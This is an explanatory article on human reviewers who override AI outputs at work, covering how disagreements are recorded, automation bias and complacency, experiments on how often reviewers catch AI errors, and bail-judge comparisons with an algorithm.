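# Human override of AI outputs at work: what to decide, record and check when a reviewer disagrees and the work goes on

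## What can happen after a reviewer rejects an AI output

Human override of AI is a person's decision to depart from an AI system's output because they judge it wrong or unsuitable. Banks, hospitals, employers, welfare offices and social media companies all use AI systems whose outputs a human reviewer checks. The output may be a score (a loan applicant's chance of defaulting), a draft, a recommendation about whom to interview, or an action that software is about to take, such as deleting a file. A rejection is the reviewer's finding that nobody should use the output as it stands.

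When a reviewer rejects an AI output, the work usually still has to be finished. An applicant still needs an answer, or a patient a diagnosis, so a person or a software setting has to determine what happens next. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the European Union's AI Act, which calls for the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Working practice often falls short of this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, looked at a range of such systems. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) identifies a recurring failure to give staff clear guidance on when to step in, which leaves some unsure whether they may challenge the system.

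### The review step

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into four activities: monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In its hospital example, a radiologist notices that an AI tool has misread a scan, judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override the tool and changes the report it generated. Separating the four activities is useful because oversight can fail at any of them. For example, a reviewer can notice a mistake but think it trivial, or think it serious but have no permission to change anything.

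Review software follows much the same sequence. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating other programs), describes how the software pauses for review. It holds the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then resumes accordingly. The company LangChain makes tools for building agents. According to its *Human in the loop*, a reviewer can approve an action, edit it, answer a question from the agent, or reject the action with feedback, in which case it does not run.

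Most workplaces also need the option to escalate, meaning to pass the case to someone with more authority or knowledge. An edit can amount to either an approval or an override. A reviewer who fixes a typing error has in practice approved the output, but one who halves a recommended loan because the full amount looks unsafe has overridden it as much as one who refuses the loan.

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen applications for business loans. The model recommends lending $80,000 to a small firm and puts the risk of default at 3%, meaning that about three in a hundred borrowers with similar figures would be expected not to repay. The reviewer finds that a customer providing 60% of the firm's revenue has given notice that it is leaving. The model used only the firm's past accounts and payment history, which look healthy because the customer was still paying at the time. The reviewer rejects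 the recommendation, but the credit manager reads the objection and still wants to make the loan.

### Three ways the work continues

If the reviewer's decision stands, the bank declines the loan or offers a smaller one. This is called an override, because the reviewer's judgement has replaced the model's output. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. This reviewer may have misread the letter, and perhaps the customer is ending one contract out of four. Somebody can check that later only if the record shows what the reviewer knew, what the model recommended and what the bank did instead.

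The enterprise architect Kaan Esendemir says in People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* that companies usually record the final outcome but do not always track the disagreement. A file marked "declined" looks the same whether the model or the reviewer turned the applicant down. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks organisations to record and analyse every override.

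If the credit manager signs the loan, the result is an overruled rejection, where the bank uses the AI output although a reviewer rejected it. The bank may well be right, but it is now lending with a specific warning in its files. If the firm fails because it lost that customer, nobody can claim that the problem was impossible to foresee. Reviewers may also stop raising objections over time if theirs are overruled without explanation.

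The record therefore has to include the objection as the reviewer put it, along with the name and reasons of the decision owner, the person who decides how the work continues and answers for the result. It should also include any condition the manager attached to the loan, such as a limit, a check or a deadline. The bank should avoid a system in which the manager's "approve" overwrites the reviewer's "reject", because the warning then disappears from the file just when it becomes important. The EDPS checklist also calls for a formal procedure, set up in advance, for disagreements between two human overseers or between a person and a system that reports high confidence in its output. The procedure should include a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, escalation to senior management.

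Sometimes nobody decides what to do about a reviewer's objection. The manager means to reply, but a default, a deadline or a queue carries the output through first. Social media offers a well-documented version of this. The Oversight Board hears appeals against the content decisions of Meta, Facebook's owner. Its *Image of gender-based violence* (2023) describes a Facebook post that mocked a Syrian activist whose photograph showed the marks of a beating. A user reported the post three times in February 2023. Meta's system automatically closes any report that nobody reviews within 48 hours, so the reports lapsed and the post stayed up. Meta looked again only after the user had appealed and the Board had taken the case. It then found that the post broke its rules and removed it. The Board's *Multiple Case Decision* covers another case, in which a user reported an explicit AI-made image resembling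 an Indian public figure. The report lapsed after 48 hours, and the user's appeal to Meta then closed automatically too.

The objectors in those cases were users, with no assigned role as reviewers, and what survived was a post and not a model's recommendation. The mechanism carries over all the same, because workplace software has timers too, and they differ a good deal in what they do with silence:

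- LangChain's review tool, in the mode that handles each action separately, keeps an unanswered request pending, and the action waits.
- In Microsoft's *Review and manage remediation actions in Office 365*, which covers security fixes that await a person's approval, pending actions time out after a week.
- Conga's *Auto-Escalating Approval Requests* describes business software that can hand an overdue request to a new approver.
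- One Identity's *Identity Manager 8.1.4*, a system for handling staff requests, has a setting for automatic approval after a certain time.

Under automatic approval, an AI output takes effect unless someone blocks it. If the bank's lending system works this way and is set to release the money on Friday, the firm will receive $80,000 that day even if the reviewer and the credit manager are still exchanging emails.

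A technical fault can have the same effect even when the reviewer answers in time. LangChain lets developers write a rule that selects which actions need review, and the software applies the rule again when the agent resumes. LangChain warns that if the rule gives a different result the second time, the action runs and "the reviewer's answer is ignored, even a reject".

Unlike when a rejection is overruled, no one in these cases weighed the objection, so no one owns the decision and there is no reasoning to examine. An entry reading "approved" would be false. An accurate record gives the setting that let the output through, when it did so, and who was holding the case. Whoever configured the timer is mostly responsible for fixing the problem.

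### Automation bias and automation complacency

Many wrong outputs go through because no reviewer objects to them. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when available evidence contradicts it. Another is automation complacency, which means checking less because the system is usually right.

A reviewer who reads the customer's letter, hesitates, looks back at the 3% score on the screen and approves the loan is showing automation bias. A complacent reviewer has seen two hundred sound recommendations in a row and no longer opens the correspondence folder, so never learns that the letter exists. The bank makes the same bad loan either way, but the fixes differ. It would have to give the complacent reviewer a reason to open the folder, and the biased reviewer grounds for trusting the letter over the score.

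*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, that attention plays a central part in both, and that both affect experts as well as novices. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which is close to complacency, people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that they could easily have checked. In the strong form, they attend to the evidence and follow the system anyway. The paper also describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut the engine down, although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist,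 25% made the same mistake.

Definitions of complacency vary, but according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* they generally require both that the person checks less often than some norm demands and that a failure follows. So an organisation can hardly accuse a reviewer of complacency if it never said how much checking it expected. A loan reviewer who skims small renewals because the bank's procedure says to is doing the job as instructed.

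Reviewers may also let an output stand because they lack time or fear trouble, rather than out of bias or complacency. From 2014 Polish job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks could refuse the computer's result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the override rate (the share of outputs from which people depart) was just under 1 in 100 in early statistics. Even so, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work in the government's own evaluation. The clerks mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

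Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish this kind of deference from automation bias, which seems right. They cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. They were concerned about what might happen to them if they disagreed with the tools, and training them to be more sceptical would not address that concern. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but cannot in practice judge independently because they lack time, evidence, authority or protection.

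### Two opposite errors

Rejecting more outputs is not always better, because reviewers can reject right outputs as well as follow wrong ones. Researchers study the tendency to reject right outputs under the name algorithm aversion. As Jovchevski and colleagues summarise it, people who have seen a system make mistakes discount or override its advice even when it demonstrably outperforms them.

Rejecting correct advice and accepting incorrect advice can both do harm. In a simulated prescribing task, Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. Someone who ignored all of the advice would have avoided the added errors but lost the benefit of the correct advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology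 experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate in view. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own view for the system's, which improved accuracy 29 times and reduced it 38 times. Always keeping their first judgement would have prevented the 38 changes for the worse but also the 29 improvements. That is a small net gain, and a somewhat better AI system would have eliminated it.

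If the bank follows a wrong output, the firm loses its main customer and fails, and the bank loses up to $80,000. If the bank rejects a right one, it refuses a firm that would have found new customers and repaid. The bank then forgoes the interest, and the firm goes without money it could have used well. This second error is harder to detect, because a default shows up in the bank's accounts but nobody can observe whether a refused firm would have repaid. A reviewer who refuses too many loans may therefore look prudent for years.

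Even when the bank lends and sees the outcome, one result cannot show whether the model or the reviewer judged better. If the model's 3% risk estimate is right, about three in a hundred such loans will still default, and a firm the reviewer was right to worry about may still repay, because a firm can lose 60% of its revenue and survive. The bank has to look at what information the model and the reviewer each had at the time and at how similar disagreements turned out.

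## Setting up the review so that reviewers catch errors and say so

It's impossible to tell from a single loan whether the model or the reviewer judged better. Researchers can tell in an experiment because they choose cases whose right answers they already know and decide in advance which AI outputs will be wrong. They then count how many of the wrong outputs reviewers let through. Several such experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that reviewers are fairly bad at catching errors. The evidence on what would help is less complete, since most of the experiments tested only a few changes on a single task.

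### How often wrong outputs get through

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to mark recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system's recommendations. The researchers told them the system was 96% accurate. But the researchers had set the recommendations by hand, and over four blocks of ten recordings they lowered the share of correct ones from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. In the last block they also mismatched each sound and its picture on the screen, as a further sign of a malfunction.

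The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the system was wrong every time. Since there were only two possible answers, they gave the system's wrong answer in 42% of those cases. Some of these were probably their own mistakes, because heart sounds are hard to judge. But half of the physicians gave an answer before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not decline significantly across the four blocks. In every block after the first, the unaided answers were more accurate than the final ones, so the physicians would have done better without the system once it became unreliable.

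Afterwards, only 12.5% of the physicians reported that the system had become less reliable, rising to just 37.5% when the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed. In the first block, the system was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81%, so they would have done better to copy its answers without reviewing them.

The decline was much steeper than a hospital would normally see, and the physicians all saw the blocks in the same order. They also had no patient in front of them and no other test results. A real malfunction might be easier to notice with that information, but it might also be harder to notice if it is subtle and the physician is busy.

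Experienced reviewers seem to catch more of an AI's errors, but still far too few. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, so the results show how radiologists respond to advice they believe is an AI's, but can't be used to predict the error rate in a clinic.

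Heart sounds and mammograms are difficult to judge, so an unsure reviewer has some reason to lean on the machine. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with a much easier task. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a provisional mark of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the student's five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair mark in a moment. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, making the 5 either too harsh or too generous. The researchers also randomly varied whether teachers were told that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

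When the provisional mark was too harsh, the teachers' marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the provisional mark and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. That is a raw difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the error under the human label. When the provisional mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

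Even when teachers had the right answers in front of them and believed a colleague had made the error, they left 1.4 points of a three-point error uncorrected. This matters at least as much as the 22%. It means that much of the trouble comes from starting with somebody else's figure, whoever produced it, and the AI label adds to this when the figure is harsh. Each teacher marked only one invented exercise, in an online survey with no real student affected, so the size of the effect in a school is unknown.

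Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left harsh AI marks unchanged because harshness made the AI look competent. This explanation is the weakest part of the paper, because they asked teachers about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and in both scenarios teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's.

### Whether the reviewer judges first

If starting from someone else's figure is the problem, the obvious remedy is to hide the figure until the reviewer has formed a view. At the bank from the earlier example, the reviewer would read the whole file, including the letter from the departing customer, and enter "decline" before seeing the model's estimate of a 3% risk of default. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think a case through before they can rely on someone else's answer.

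Schlicker and colleagues tested whether physicians catch more errors when they judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation. In their experiment, 24 physicians classified each heart sound first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation, while another 24 saw the recommendation from the start. The researchers expected the first group to do better, but across the whole experiment it did no better than the second. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, it did worse, getting 52% right compared with 65% for the second group. The groups were small and the statistical evidence for that reversal is modest, so the safer conclusion is that judging first brought no benefit here.

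The confidence ratings point to a possible reason. Physicians who judged first grew less sure of their unaided answers as the experiment went on, although those answers stayed as accurate as before. They had heard that the system was 96% accurate, and its answers kept contradicting theirs, so many apparently concluded that they were wrong. Schlicker and colleagues offer this interpretation tentatively, but it fits the finding that the physicians' confidence fell before their trust in the system did.

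Other evidence gives more support to having reviewers judge for themselves before seeing the AI's output. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view, especially if they also saw its explanation first. But deferring less helps only when the AI is wrong. The pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment described earlier also made their own estimate first, and when they later switched to the AI's figure, their estimates got worse slightly more often than they improved.

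The handling of the reviewer's first answer probably matters a good deal. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians could abandon their first answers without explaining why, and in the later blocks those answers were on average more accurate than the final ones. A workplace could instead store the first answer and pass any mismatch with the AI to a second person. Neither experiment tried this, so we don't know whether it would catch more errors, but it would at least keep a record of the disagreement. However, the reviewer would have to work through every case from scratch, including the many the AI got right. For a high-volume task, that may use up most of the time the AI was meant to save.

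### Whether the reviewer sees an explanation

Many AI products show a reason beside the recommendation, which should help reviewers look for flaws in the reasoning. But large language models (systems that generate text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) produce their reasons the same way they produce any other text. The reasons make a plausible case for the recommendation but may not reflect how the model arrived at it.

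*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on a real task. For a health competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social ventures, 72 experts and 156 volunteers decided which of 48 entries should go through to the next round. Some decided alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Experts and volunteers responded alike. Those with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those who decided alone. On criteria that called for personal judgement, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when the recommendation came with a rationale.

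The team has since revised its account of whether all this led to better decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, both groups with AI help did better than the people working alone, but adding rationales brought no further improvement. In a 2026 version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations, mostly because the rationales led screeners to turn down entries that an independent expert panel would have let through. That version judged decisions against the panel's opinion, and nobody knows which ventures would have succeeded. In both later versions, the written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI but no more accurate.

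As with the Greek teachers, people here were most willing to go along with an AI when its verdict was negative. This suggests that a bank needs to check recommendations to refuse a loan at least as much as recommendations to grant one.

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions, with money at stake. Explanations of the AI's advice raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If those two effects held at any level of AI accuracy, explanations would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 52% of the time. With an AI that was right in 90% of cases, the net gain would be roughly 3.4 points (0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6). An organisation that looked only at average accuracy would see an improvement, even though the reviewers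 it employs to catch the AI's mistakes would be catching fewer of them.

Explanations can also lead people to override an AI more often without making their overrides more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment with an AI system that read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants saw the words behind each prediction highlighted. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the prediction when those words concerned gender ("he", "she") than when they concerned the job, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

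Reviewers may also have reasons to avoid an AI's explanations. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of default. When an explanation revealed that the AI marked down women or non-white borrowers, participants became more likely to override it, even though following it would have earned more. But when their own bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A bank that counts explanations available on request as a safeguard should check whether reviewers open them.

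Chan's work also contains the best argument for keeping explanations. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. An explanation would complement what the loan reviewer knows in the same way. If the screen shows that the model used the firm's past accounts and payment history, the reviewer can see at once that the 3% doesn't account for the customer's letter.

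How easy an explanation is to check may determine whether it is useful or merely persuasive. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* notes that many papers have found no reduction in over-reliance from explanations, and describes research on whether that would change if explanations took less mental effort to scrutinise. A reviewer can check a dated list of the documents the model used against the file in a few seconds. But a fluent paragraph about a firm's sound prospects takes about as much work to check as its loan application, and most people will accept the paragraph without checking it.

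### How much work a rejection causes

In most review software, approving takes one click, while rejecting opens a form. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how this extra work affects reviewers. The study showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables each from company reports and asked whether the greenhouse gas figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

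Workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures. They let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer right ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 68% when a correction was compulsory and 66% when it was not, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the workers were and how long they took. The small extra effort seems to have made workers less likely to reject figures in general, whether right or wrong.

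Whether that is harmful depends on the consequences of errors. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, a far higher share than most workplaces would tolerate. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a small hurdle might improve average accuracy by discouraging false alarms. At the bank, though, a missed error can cost up to $80,000, while a colleague can clear up a false alarm in ten minutes. The bank should therefore make rejecting easy.

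Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge whether an output is right and another correct the wrong ones. The loan reviewer would then tick "do not use as it stands", add a line pointing to the letter, and leave the reworked risk estimate to an analyst. Another option is to ask the reviewer for one line of reasons for either decision, so that approving no longer saves effort. No trial has tested either arrangement yet. Beck and colleagues raise as an open question whether loan officers too reject less when a rejection requires extra paperwork.

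In the same experiment, half of the workers heard that the most accurate tenth would receive a £0.75 bonus, but they were no more accurate than the rest. The bonus was small and most workers could expect not to win it, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of larger bonuses. The workers may also have been trying already and found the harder tables too difficult.

### Who reviews

The error types in *Bias in the Loop* support that last suspicion. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the reporting rules. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers handled it properly. Such cases need a reviewer who knows the subject, and redesigning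 the screen will not make up for a lack of that knowledge.

Attitude to AI is a less dependable guide. About 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. The more sceptical workers missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues found that attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. In the experiment on Greek teachers, the reluctance to correct a harsh AI mark appeared mainly among those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The estimates for these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so the differences are uncertain.

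It is too early to start recruiting sceptics, however. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians decided how much of a drug to give patients whom an AI had sorted by sensitivity to the treatment. The sorting was wrong, but most physicians still gave more doses to the patients labelled highly sensitive. Contrary to what the researchers expected, neither the physicians' attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought it was made any difference. Sceptics would also tend to reject more correct outputs, so the bank would refuse sound firms.

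Testing people on the task itself is more direct. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a face-recognition study of nearly 4,000 participants, whose ability to tell faces apart varied widely. Those who scored highest on a standard test agreed most with six face-recognition systems about which faces looked alike. David Dobolyi, the lead researcher, argues for measuring each reviewer's skill, just as one would measure an AI model's. That seems right, but the study measured how often people agreed with the systems, not how many of the systems' errors they caught. A reviewer whose judgments match the software's might well confuse the same lookalikes. The test should therefore include cases that the AI got wrong, which an organisation can collect from its own past mistakes or plant (as a later section explains).

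The cheapest kind of training is a warning that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of people who had been warned said at the end of a classification task that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how many of the AI's recommendations had been wrong, about 24% and 21%. It is also easier to say afterwards that one noticed errors than to stop them at the time. A warning costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to leave it out, but an organisation should not expect much from it alone.

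### How much time they have

The Polish job-centre clerks described earlier rarely overrode their scoring system, partly because they lacked time. People stick more closely to an AI's first suggestion when they have to decide quickly, according to research cited by Beck and colleagues.

Giving reviewers more time does not guarantee that they will catch more errors. In the emissions experiment, the total time a worker spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy. A fuller analysis that took account of the workers' characteristics did find that slower workers were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on a wrong figure and 55 on a right one, so on average they did not slow down when a figure was wrong. Extra time probably helps most when a reviewer already suspects something and wants to follow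 it up, as the loan reviewer would by phoning the firm about the letter.

That time becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating careful checking may cost organisations more as AI systems become more reliable. If a proper check takes five minutes and one output in ten is wrong, a reviewer spends 50 minutes checking for each error there is to find. If one in 200 is wrong, it takes nearly 17 hours. At that rate, a reviewer who skipped the checks would get the same result as a careful one in 199 cases out of 200, so a manager could hardly tell them apart by their results.

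Automation complacency grows in these conditions, and urging people to stay alert does nothing to change them. An organisation can instead have reviewers check fewer outputs more thoroughly. The bank might send reviewers every loan above a certain size and every file containing documents the model did not read, and let the small renewals through with occasional spot checks. It would accept some errors among the renewals so that reviewers could examine the other files closely.

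### Why a reviewer may doubt an output and still follow it

A reviewer can notice an error, or strongly suspect one, and still keep quiet. One motive is self-protection, as with the Canadian judges and lawyers mentioned earlier.

Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) found signs of the same motive in actual bail decisions. Albright compared cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. A recommendation to be lenient made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation meant judges would face less personal blame for a mistake, whatever they thought of the defendant. If a released defendant committed a violent crime, the judge could point out that the algorithm had advised release.

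Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess (2022) modeled this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, the recommendation acts as a default, and a decision-maker incurs a penalty for departing from it. Suppose, for example, that a reviewer expects one unit of blame for a bad result after following the AI and three units for a bad result after overriding it. If the reviewer thinks the AI is wrong with probability *q*, the expected blame is *q* for following it and 3(1 − *q*) for overriding it. Overriding carries less expected blame only when *q* is above 75%, so a reviewer who is 60% or 70% sure that the output is wrong will approve it, which is sensible from a personal point of view. If both kinds of mistake carried equal blame, the threshold would be 50%.

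At the bank, a reviewer who overrides a recommendation to lend will hardly ever be proved wrong, since nobody finds out how a refused firm would have done. A reviewer who overrides a recommendation to refuse is far more open to blame, because if the firm defaults, the file will show that the model recommended refusal and a named person approved the loan anyway. This may be one more reason why people go along with negative outputs, although neither the teachers nor the MIT Solve screeners faced anything like that risk.

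McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm could sometimes withhold its recommendation, so that the reviewer has no default to depart from. A bank could do this when the model is close to undecided on an application, and show the reviewer only the file. The proposal comes from theory and still needs a workplace trial.

Concern about appearances can also make people follow an AI too little. For *Barriers to AI Adoption: Image Concerns at Work* (2025), David Almog hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They had a chance of further work if an evaluator thought well of them. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed it less and their results got worse. They feared that relying on the AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement.

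So a manager who watches how often each reviewer overrides can distort the reviews in either direction, depending on what the reviewers think the manager wants. If overrides lead to awkward questions, reviewers will approve outputs they doubt, and if the office admires independence, some will reject outputs they should have accepted. It makes more sense for the manager to check whether the reasons given for both approvals and rejections fitted the evidence available at the time. The bank could also put in writing that a reasoned decision is not a fault merely because it turned out wrong, whether the reviewer rejected a firm that would have repaid or approved one that did not.

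### Which choices the evidence supports

An organisation should not rely on individual reviewers to notice that a system has started to fail, since most of the physicians missed a fall from 90% to zero within forty cases. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to watch for this, because they can compare results across many patients while a physician sees one at a time. There is also a good case for choosing reviewers who know the subject, because people without that knowledge mostly missed the errors that depended on knowing the rules.

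The evidence is strong enough to stop treating the model's written explanation as a safeguard. Showing reviewers which documents the model used, and how recent they are, is a sensible replacement but still needs testing. There is good evidence that making outputs quick to reject lets fewer errors through, but it also causes more false alarms, so it suits work in which a missed error is much worse than a second look.

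Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's output has not been shown to catch more errors. An organisation might still do it to keep a record of what the reviewer first thought. No evidence so far supports small bonuses, and selecting reviewers by their attitude to AI has had mixed results. The case for protecting reviewers from blame rests on a good explanation of why people stay silent, but none of these experiments varied the blame to see whether more people spoke up.

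An organisation can settle most of these doubts itself. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of the same screen and counted the errors people missed with each version. A bank that handles a few hundred applications a month could do the same, showing half of its reviewers the model's score from the start and the other half only after they have answered. It would need a set of past loans whose outcomes it already knows, and it should count missed errors and false alarms separately.

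## Deciding whether to follow the reviewer or the model

A bank that tests its reviewers on past loan applications can use only the ones it approved, because it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. These missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether overrides improve decisions in real work.

Unseen outcomes also keep people from learning on the job. A reviewer who always refuses firms with one dominant customer never sees the result that could prove the habit wrong. In theoretical work cited by Qi and Wang (2026) in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, De Véricourt and Gurkan found that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little.

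### Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) made one of the most careful attempts to get around the problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which covers 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a risk score for each defendant and a recommendation to release or detain, which they were free to ignore. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

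When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Making assumptions about these missing outcomes doesn't show whether the judge or the algorithm decides better. When Angelova and colleagues assumed the best about every detained defendant and then the worst, they found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

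Judges also differ in how much risk they accept. A lenient judge may see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at telling who is risky. (Likewise, a credit manager who will accept a 5% risk of default when the bank's policy says 3% disagrees with the policy, not with the model.) To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They worked this out in three steps:

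1. They estimated how much misconduct there would be if the court released everyone below a given score. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below the score, which brought their results close to the missing figure. The researchers drew a line through all the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%.
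2. They repeated this for a range of scores, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
3. They compared each judge's actual misconduct rate with the algorithm's at the same release rate, and allowed for chance when counting how many judges did worse.

If the court had released every defendant, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct. If it had released only the 84.5% the algorithm recommended, the rate among those released would have been 13.8%. A judge who released the same share of defendants and saw misconduct from 16% of those released therefore did worse than the algorithm. The judge also did worse than random release would have, since that gives 14.7% at any release rate.

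On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than a random draw, though this is a rough estimate with a standard error of 14 points. The 90% figure is more reliable. The version Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same 90% and 10%.

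At a release rate of 84.5%, the algorithm did only 0.9 points better than a lottery. The result is therefore stronger evidence that most of the overrides went badly than that the algorithm predicts well.

Angelova and colleagues tested several goals the judges may have had other than a low misconduct rate, such as preventing violence. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the other judges had not traded accuracy for fairness.

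It is less clear how far the result extends beyond bail. These judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A loan reviewer who can phone the firm is more likely to learn something useful.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The split is rough, because the weaker group includes only judges who, based on the data, were at least 90% likely to do worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group includes everyone else. Even so, the stronger group lowered misconduct by about 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the weaker group raised it by 3.5.

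Judges with a past career in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. No other trait predicted which group a judge belonged to, including experience and a law degree. The number of overrides didn't predict it either, since both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

The difference came from how the judges used information that the algorithm did not have. The researchers built a statistical imitation of each group, which predicted the group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs. The two imitations performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. Judges in the stronger group did better than their imitation, so whatever else they considered helped them. Those in the weaker group did worse than theirs and would have improved by ignoring everything outside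 the algorithm's inputs.

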